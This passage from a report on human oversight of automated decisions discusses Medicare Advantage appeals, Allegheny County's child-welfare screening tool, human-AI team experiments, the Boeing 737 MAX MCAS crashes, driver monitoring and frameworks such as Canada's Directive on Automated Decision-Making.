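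### Whether appeals can stand in for review

A Medicare Advantage patient who loses coverage can appeal to an independent organisation, ask it to reconsider, and then go to an administrative judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. The reviewers don't work for the insurer and have no reason to meet its targets. They look at the patient's own circumstances and can restore her benefits. This may be the best human review in the process for patients who appeal.

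Most people don't appeal denials. The complaint puts the share who do at about 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, plans bought under the Affordable Care Act. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of care.

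The success rate does not show how often denials are wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win by sending in medical records the insurer had not seen. The other 88% of denials were not necessarily right, either. The table shows what would follow from different error rates among the unchallenged denials, assuming that every successful appeal reversed a wrong denial and that exactly 80% of appeals succeeded.

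| Share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 307,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 870,000 | 35% |
| 40% | 1.43 million | 21% |
| 80% | 2.56 million | 12% |

If even one in five of the unchallenged denials was wrong, appeals left about two-thirds of the mistakes in place. An insurer or a regulator could find out which row is closest by having independent doctors review a random sample of these denials. A sample of 400 cases would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. Like sampling the people a falls tool does not flag, this method does not depend on anyone complaining.

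Insurers decide whether to cover post-hospital care before or during the stay, so a patient who loses coverage has to pay for more days herself or leave while she waits for the result of an appeal. If she leaves and later wins, she cannot recover the weeks of therapy she missed. Partly for this reason, the court in the Lokken case let the plaintiffs sue without completing the appeals process. For that ruling only, it also accepted their allegations that the company issued new denials after successful appeals and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that no case ever completed it.

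People on Medicaid home-care programmes face other obstacles. Appeals are burdensome, free legal help is limited, and applicants often can't find out how the system reached its result, according to Tech Policy Press. A successful appeal also doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person with the same problem has to appeal too. In Arkansas it took a joint lawsuit to expose the mistake about diabetes and stop the system for everyone.

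Appeals would protect more people if insurers had to keep paying until the first independent decision. The Minnesota court noted that it had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case in which benefits continued during the appeal. Insurers would pay for some unneeded days, and more patients would appeal, some only to gain time. Giving the independent organisation a deadline of two or three days could limit the cost. Patients too ill to fill in a form would still lose their coverage unless insurers had to send every decision to end a stay for independent review, whether or not the patient appealed.

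## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: whether people catch a tool's errors

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They can overrule their algorithm, unlike the nurses in Arkansas, who had no power to add hours of care even when they could see that a patient needed more. A software fault once gave the call workers some wrong scores, which let researchers check whether the workers followed them.

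### A call, a score and a decision

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant people, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper by the county's Department of Human Services. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool then scores the family's risk from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest. The screener considers the score, the call and the records, and decides whether to send an investigator.

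The county has used the tool since August 2016. In the first version, one model estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. The county introduced a second version in December 2018. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) describes the tool as predicting foster care placement.

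Foster care placement is an imperfect measure of harm because it depends on the authorities' decisions. A child can suffer abuse that nobody discovers, and a family that the authorities already watch closely may be more likely to have a child removed.

If a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

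### What workers did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied decisions from January 2015 to December 2017. During the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The researchers compared the score each worker saw with the score the model would have given with the right data. The second score is "correct" only in that it uses the right data, and the model could still be wrong about the child.

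The analysis covered 11,802 reports, leaving out calls that the county had to investigate by law, such as those about sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation. If workers had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

| Score the worker saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
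|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Too low for the label | 57% |

Workers did well when the score was too low. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Among the families they visited with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had therefore picked out families whom a colleague also thought needed help.

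Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top range, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. In the top range, they investigated 57% of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all families. Some of the mislabelled families may have had an intrusive visit because of a database fault.

The workers may not have recognised any of these scores as errors. They could read the correct records themselves, so a worker who ignored the tool and relied on the records and the call would still seem to be correcting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers did take the tool into account. Once it was in use, the county investigated 71% of the families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58% of similar families before, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

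But the displayed score can't explain the whole increase if workers investigated such families just as often when it was low. Workers may have started reading family histories more carefully, or something else may have changed at the county, although the researchers found no change in its policies or in the kinds of calls it received. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so the evidence on very large errors comes from fewer cases.

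### Racial gaps with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with an imagined rule under which the county would investigate every family the tool rated high risk. After the county sent the researchers better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations. "Right" in the table means right about the outcomes the tool predicts.

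| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Tool alone: decisions that were right | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Workers with the tool: decisions that were right | 46.5% | 50.4% |

On the corrected data, the gap between the shares of Black and white children in investigated families was 7.1 percentage points with the workers and would have been 17.9 with the tool alone. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more children overall, which tends to widen a gap measured in points. But the relative gap was also smaller with the workers. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be in an investigated family, compared with 36% under the tool alone.

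The gap was already 7.8 points before the county had a tool, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening it and did little to narrow it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that call screeners have to reduce the tool's biases. This matters beyond Allegheny County because 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021.

The tool alone at first looked 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, then 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is better. An investigation can itself lead to a foster care placement, which then makes a high score look right. The workers also disagreed with the tool's choice of what to predict, so it is unfair to judge them on how well they predicted it.

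A smaller racial gap isn't necessarily an improvement if it means the county overlooks Black children who are in danger. Checking for this would require a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the child-protection agency's decisions.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used such a measure to test a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. After they hear the allegation, someone looks up a score from 1 to 20. The model mainly uses the family's past contact with child protection and has no information about the current allegation. A score of 20 means a 48% chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years, while a score of 1 means less than 0.5%.

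The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. Teams could ignore the scores but recorded them in at least 73% of the cases where they were available.

Grimon and Mills then counted six kinds of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, starting 30 days after the report. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer injury admissions (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17). A combined index of all six kinds was 0.05 standard deviations lower. If the tool had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20 for the index and one time in 15 for injuries.

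This result is promising but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Repeat reports and removals to foster care did not clearly change, though the trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals. The trial also belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Both were on the team that won the contract to build Allegheny's tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A trial in another county, run by people with no connection to the tools, would make the result much more convincing.

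Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool. With the scores, they chose different families, but they did not investigate high-scoring families more often. When teams had the scores, investigators found injuries more often, by 5 percentage points from a base of 6%, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often.

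Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the new allegation signalled a change. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well as the score. A trial could test this by showing some teams a plain list of past reports.

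The findings on race are weaker. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children; with the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups of children. The researchers later traced that result to an error in their use of statistical software, and the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

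The law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy by assuming that the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, it did no better than the teams using it. They also considered requiring an investigation above a certain score, as Allegheny's label nearly does. When teams worked without the tool, harm to children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate was 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so a compulsory rule would have added little.

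The trial therefore gives good reason to think that people made better decisions with the tool than without it. It didn't test whether they caught wrong scores, because nobody knew which scores were wrong.

### When checking makes a good tool worse

An organisation that could let a tool decide alone also needs to know whether adding a person improves the decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review mentioned earlier, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

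In these experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by 0.64. The comparison with people alone is the relevant one for a county that must have a person decide, and it favours using the tool. If a firm is free to automate the decision, it should consider the shortfall against the better of the two, which is a reason not to combine them.

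The results also differed widely depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining them with the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI alone was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

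Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Some simple algebra shows why this matters so much. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer changes a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *s* of its right ones. She makes the results more accurate only if:

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

| How often the tool is right | How many times likelier she must be to change a wrong answer than a right one |
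|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

When people checked the AI's answers about hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. That would happen if they changed 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, even though they would be twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. As a tool improves, a reviewer has to become much more selective to help.

The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a child in danger is far worse than an unnecessary visit, a reviewer who adds families to the list could be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy.

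Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in the pooled results. Dividing the task so that the AI did only the parts it was better at looked more promising, but only three experiments had tried it. Results varied widely between experiments, and many of the experiments used students or people recruited online, so the average doesn't reliably predict what will happen in a particular workplace.

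### Discriminatory advice

Regulators also want human overseers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they do (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had no AI. Others had either a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

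The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI changed whom they chose. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

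A low rate of agreement with a tool doesn't show that people are protecting anyone from it. Even when people often reject the tool's advice, it can still shift their average decision, and a small shift across thousands of applications affects many people.

The experiment made overseeing the AI harder than it is in many real workplaces. The professionals saw only a few characteristics of each applicant, and the AI used the same information. They also earned money according to how well the applicants they chose had done. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, including the discriminatory one. But in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that real employers can create the same pressure.

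### Why people caught errors in some places and not in others

Workers in both counties had information the tool lacked. In Colorado they heard the allegation, which the model did not use. In Allegheny they had the call and could open the correct records while the software was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this extra information a key reason for the good results, along with the workers' experience of making these decisions before they had the tool. People hired since then may never have learned to decide without a score, so the result from 2016 and 2017 may not apply to them. In the European experiment, by contrast, someone who suspected a grade was wrong had nothing else to check it against.

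People also need to be free to disagree with a tool. Allegheny's workers, with their supervisors' approval, declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory, and Colorado's workers faced no penalty for ignoring the score. But that freedom alone doesn't ensure that people catch a tool's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that American judges often detained defendants despite advice to release them. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

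One possible reason for the difference is that call workers have a limited number of investigators. If they send one to a family that doesn't need a visit, another family may not get a visit. A judge can detain one more defendant without having to release another. Judges may also expect more criticism for releasing a dangerous person than for detaining a harmless one.

Having more time probably helps as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice. In Colorado, the benefits were greater in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Teams spent longer on harder cases, though, so the extra time may not have caused the greater benefits.

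Feedback is harder to provide, because a call worker who decides against an investigation may never hear of the family again. The professionals in the European experiment said they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own without knowing how decisions turned out. A county could tell workers what investigators found and follow up a sample of the families it did not visit. None of these studies tested whether that would help.

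Automation bias can lead people to do nothing because a system raised no alarm, or to act on a false alarm. Green describes both, and gives the example of London police who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It is hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision, because someone has to know what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. The fault in Allegheny's tool was unusually informative because the researchers could recalculate the scores.

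### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, official guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he says, the policies make a bad algorithm look acceptable because somebody is checking it, and let the agency and its supplier blame that person when something goes wrong.

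He cites Allegheny County as an agency that defends its tool this way. The county said the tool had few, if any, unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their discretion.

Green wants what he calls institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it plans to rely on is effective. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. Green argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even if a person checks each result. The Joint Research Centre reached a similar view from its experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a move from individual oversight to a wider system of technical checks, training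 and monitoring.

Green is right that agencies should have to show that their reviewers help, because the evidence gives no reason to assume they do. But his evidence doesn't support dropping individual review everywhere. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, and the Colorado trial came later. A tool like Colorado's also can't replace the workers, because its score doesn't account for what the caller has just said. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably get a low score, even though the law requires an investigation.

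Green's proposal would allow individual review that an agency has shown to work, so he and defenders of individual review may disagree mainly about who has to prove what. His standard should also apply to people working without a tool. If the Colorado results are right, children come to avoidable harm while an agency waits for public approval to use a helpful tool.

The fault in Allegheny's software shows why a county needs both kinds of oversight. Approval before the launch might well have missed a problem that appeared only when the software ran on live data. Workers who could read the records seem to have protected many of the children whose scores were too low, but they apparently didn't realise that the software was faulty, so they couldn't get it fixed. Somebody had to compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones to find the fault.

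To produce the evidence Green asks for, a county could test workers on closed cases, some with planted wrong scores, and measure what share of the wrong scores and what share of the right scores they reject. These are the two rates in the formula above. Planting wrong scores in live calls would be unethical, and workers may behave differently on closed cases because no child is at risk. So the county should also recalculate a sample of live scores every week and compare them with the scores workers saw.

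## The Boeing 737 MAX: people as the backup

Call workers in Allegheny County could read a family's records before acting on a score, whereas pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to notice and undo what the flight-control software had already done. On two flights, a wrong sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa.

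### How MCAS worked

Boeing named the software the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX was an older 737 design updated with larger engines, which Boeing had to mount higher and farther forward. When the nose pointed steeply up relative to the oncoming air, the new engines tended to raise it further, and the control column felt lighter than safety rules allow. The 737 MAX does not normally fly in these conditions, according to a review by the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft (FAA, 2020). But the rules still apply, and Boeing chose to meet them with MCAS.

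MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how the original version worked.

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.
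2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the angle was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. On the accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.
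5. The pilots could cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches, and then had to adjust it by hand.

When the sensor worked, its reading fell as the nose dropped, and MCAS stopped. A faulty sensor could keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS kept activating. Each command also moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

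Boeing first let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, it extended MCAS to low speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If a movement of 2.5 degrees takes ten seconds, one of 0.6 degrees takes about two and a half. Under the new limit, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would face about one degree of movement and one who took ten seconds would face all 2.5, so the redesign made a slow reaction much more dangerous.

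### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing had to rate an unintended MCAS movement as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It chose "major", meaning the fault might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. The NTSB explains that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

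Federal guidance gives pilots four seconds to respond, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. ThePrint's account of Indonesia's final accident report divides this into one second to recognise the failure and three to react.

Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but got none of the false warnings the same fault would set off. Boeing repeated the pilot evaluation after the 2016 redesign and kept the "major" rating.

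Boeing already had evidence against the four-second figure. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to give this result to the FAA. Four Boeing employees knew of it while they were representing the FAA, but the House Committee found no evidence that any of them passed it on.

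The aviation blog Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) argues that a "hazardous" rating would have required a fail-safe design with two channels. If so, Boeing's confidence in the pilots helped justify relying on one sensor, and that reliance made the pilots' reaction essential.

### What three crews faced

The fault first appeared on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. A mechanic had fitted a replacement sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, and it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew landed safely, but according to ThePrint they took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand and stop MCAS, 55 times the assumed four seconds. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but did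 not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches.

The next day's crew therefore did not have the most useful information. As they took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall (a loss of lift). The two sides of the cockpit also showed different speeds and altitudes. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so a crew who knew about it would have had a reason to keep them extended. The crew retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. They countered every activation except the last few, which they only partly corrected.

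On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's display showed a sudden drop in speed and an instruction to put the nose ten degrees below the horizon. The NTSB lists alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes among the flight's warnings, but according to SKYbrary, neither flight recorder shows that the pilots saw these alerts.

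This crew used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed pilots to do after the Lion Air crash. But they had not fully corrected the earlier movements, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored the power and briefly used the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Decisions made years before the flights

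In 2011 Boeing, competing with Airbus's new A320neo, chose to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money, and this aim influenced later choices.

In 2012 Boeing considered an indicator to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but made it part of an existing warning. In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed reading that pilots could have compared with the measured one, partly to save money and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and expensive to give the 737 a system that helps pilots prioritise several alerts at once, which every other Boeing airliner family has.

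Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, obtained by the House Committee, record a warning that presenting MCAS as something new could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. One of them was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee permitted to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

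In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved the increase in MCAS's authority. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA could have been an independent check, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure". The House Committee also found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which makes it hard to trace responsibility to a designer in the way meaningful human control requires.

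### Whether the pilot ever decided

MCAS decided when to push the nose down. The pilots were not a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, because the stabiliser moved without their approval. They could undo each movement, and could stop further movements by using the cutout switches early enough, as the first Lion Air crew did. So "the pilot decides" was true in the sense that pilots had the means to intervene.

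Pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, and it is the same whatever the cause. Boeing could therefore fairly argue that they didn't need to know about MCAS, but it expected them to recognise the fault from *continuous* movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser for some seconds, stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, and began again later, so a pilot who had just corrected the problem might reasonably think it was over.

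Boeing made pilots responsible for rescuing the aircraft but withheld knowledge that would have helped them do it. They couldn't supervise a system they didn't know existed. A safety calculation assumed that the pilot would decide what to do, but nobody had tested that assumption under the conditions the pilots would face.

### Crew training or design

The journalist William Langewiesche argues that the crews' performance was critical, and there is evidence for this. One crew survived the same fault. Air Data News reports that the Lion Air co-pilot struggled with procedures he should have memorised. The Ethiopian co-pilot had only 207 hours on the 737, and his captain had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, by Creedy (2019), reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed pilot errors and maintenance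 as well as design and certification.

The pattern is common in aviation. *Human-in-Loop Decision-Making and Autonomy* (2022) reviewed 26 accident reports from 2016 to 2022 and found that departing from standard procedures was the most common contributing factor, though accidents rarely had a single cause. The count can't show why crews departed from procedures, but a confusing cockpit is one possible reason.

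Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, recreated the warnings in a simulator. He told Congress that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews could have "run out of time and altitude". Both Lion Air pilots were experienced on the 737, the captain with more than 5,100 hours and the co-pilot with more than 4,200.

The case against the design is stronger, because an ordinary crew will eventually face a fault that only an unusually good or lucky crew can survive. Better training might have saved either aircraft, but three crews met the fault and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that survived had help from a third pilot. Boeing's test pilot reacted too slowly in a simulator, and airlines couldn't train pilots to handle a system that Boeing had left out of the manual.

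### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The table lists the main changes from the FAA review. The second column is an interpretation.

| Change | Effect on people's roles |
|---|---|
| MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Pilots no longer have to rescue the aircraft from one bad sensor |
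| MCAS acts once per high-angle event, and using the trim switches doesn't restart it | Pilots can override it, and their correction lasts |
| A limit on stabiliser movement preserves enough control through the column | Pilots can always fly the aircraft by basic technique |
| A monitor compares the flight computers and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands | Pilots no longer have to react quickly to a rare computer fault |
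| The warning that the sensors disagree works on every aircraft; before, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | Pilots can supervise, because they can see a likely cause |
| Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must train on MCAS | Pilots know what they are supervising |
| Repairers make an independent final check of each sensor, and airlines had to test both sensors before each aircraft returned | Maintenance staff can catch a bad sensor before take-off |
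| The FAA kept all the compliance decisions on the redesign for itself | The regulator reviews the design independently of Boeing |

Some of these changes let pilots supervise and override again, while others removed a job that pilots could not do reliably. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing and the FAA also tested the new design with airline crews chosen to represent the pilots who would fly it.

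These changes fixed only the 737 MAX. In 2019 the NTSB warned that manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for other designs. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers that assume pilots will respond quickly to a failure to consider every alert that might accompany it.

### Drivers as the backup

Some cars can steer and control their speed but need the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Unlike a pilot, the driver is a customer who may have had no training. No manager supervises her, and she often drives alone. Driver monitoring systems are meant to make sure she pays attention, but she has a reason to fool them because she bought the automated system to make driving easier.

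The simplest kind of driver monitoring detects movement of the steering wheel. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out that a driver with one hand on the wheel can still be using a phone. The paper cites a long-term study from 2021 in which Tesla drivers looked at the road less when they used Autopilot, a driver assistance system that relied on this kind of check. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to fool, though they raise more concerns about privacy. These findings are several years old, and newer cars may do better.

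Rules in 2023 put most of the burden on the driver. The UK Highway Code made drivers responsible at all times when using driver assistance. United Nations rules required driver monitoring in cars with more automation. An American industry group wanted it in all cars that need constant supervision, but would have accepted steering-wheel detection.

Even a perfect attention check wouldn't show whether a driver understands what the car can do. She may watch the road carefully but expect the car to make a turn that it can't make, especially if her previous car could. By the time she realises, it may be too late to steer. Like a care worker who receives a falls alert, she needs time to respond as well as a reason to. Carmakers can reduce the danger by limiting where the system works and by testing takeovers with ordinary customers who don't know when one is coming.

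## The questions to ask before automating a decision

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a fault before it had properly tested whether they could. An organisation can avoid this kind of mistake by asking questions before it builds the system. Researchers, lawyers, regulators and governments have drawn up frameworks for this. The frameworks differ mainly in how early they apply and how closely they tie the human role to the risk.

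### Four questions and a transparency record

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* sets out four questions:

1. Should the organisation use the system at all, given its risks?
2. If so, does a person need to intervene, and under what conditions?
3. How much human oversight does the operation as a whole need?
4. Can people feasibly provide that oversight?

The second and third questions can have different answers. During surgery, someone will almost certainly monitor the anaesthetic, even if a machine controls part of it. Nobody needs to approve each plant that a weed-spraying machine sprays, but a farmer may still want to check how much weedkiller it uses overall.

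Feasibility comes last, but it can change the answer to the first question. The falls researchers concluded that nobody could actively review thousands of scores. An organisation in that position has to return to the first question and ask whether the system is acceptable without such a review. The four questions also depend on everyone agreeing which decision the system makes, and the falls team did not agree on this.

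The European Law Institute published its guiding principles on automated decisions in 2022. It found that EU rules on the subject were scattered across different laws and sometimes too costly or complex to follow, so it tried to give organisations a single framework. This should help them find their legal duties, but a council could meet them all and still have a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

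In the UK, public bodies can describe their tools in a government template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The council in the falls study used the template to assess risks, but only after the tool was built, when changing what the tool predicted would have meant rebuilding it. The researchers recommend that developers, staff and the people affected take part in risk assessments, and that organisations publish the results. An older person who had fallen and told nobody could have pointed out that case notes miss unreported falls.

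The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a more recent list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. It is a self-assessment for those institutions that focuses on the working conditions of the people who oversee a system, and it covers training, workload, authority and audits. It is the most practical of these lists for someone designing a reviewer's job, but it assumes the system already exists.

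### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019 and amended in June 2025, covers about 97 federal institutions and bases the human role on a score. Before using a system, a department has to complete a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum risk points for each area.

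| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups the project serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, how long effects last |
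| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, bias, accuracy |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The questions about reducing risk are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 62 of these points (80%) deducts 15% from its risk score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is in.

The next table combines the current score ranges with the requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

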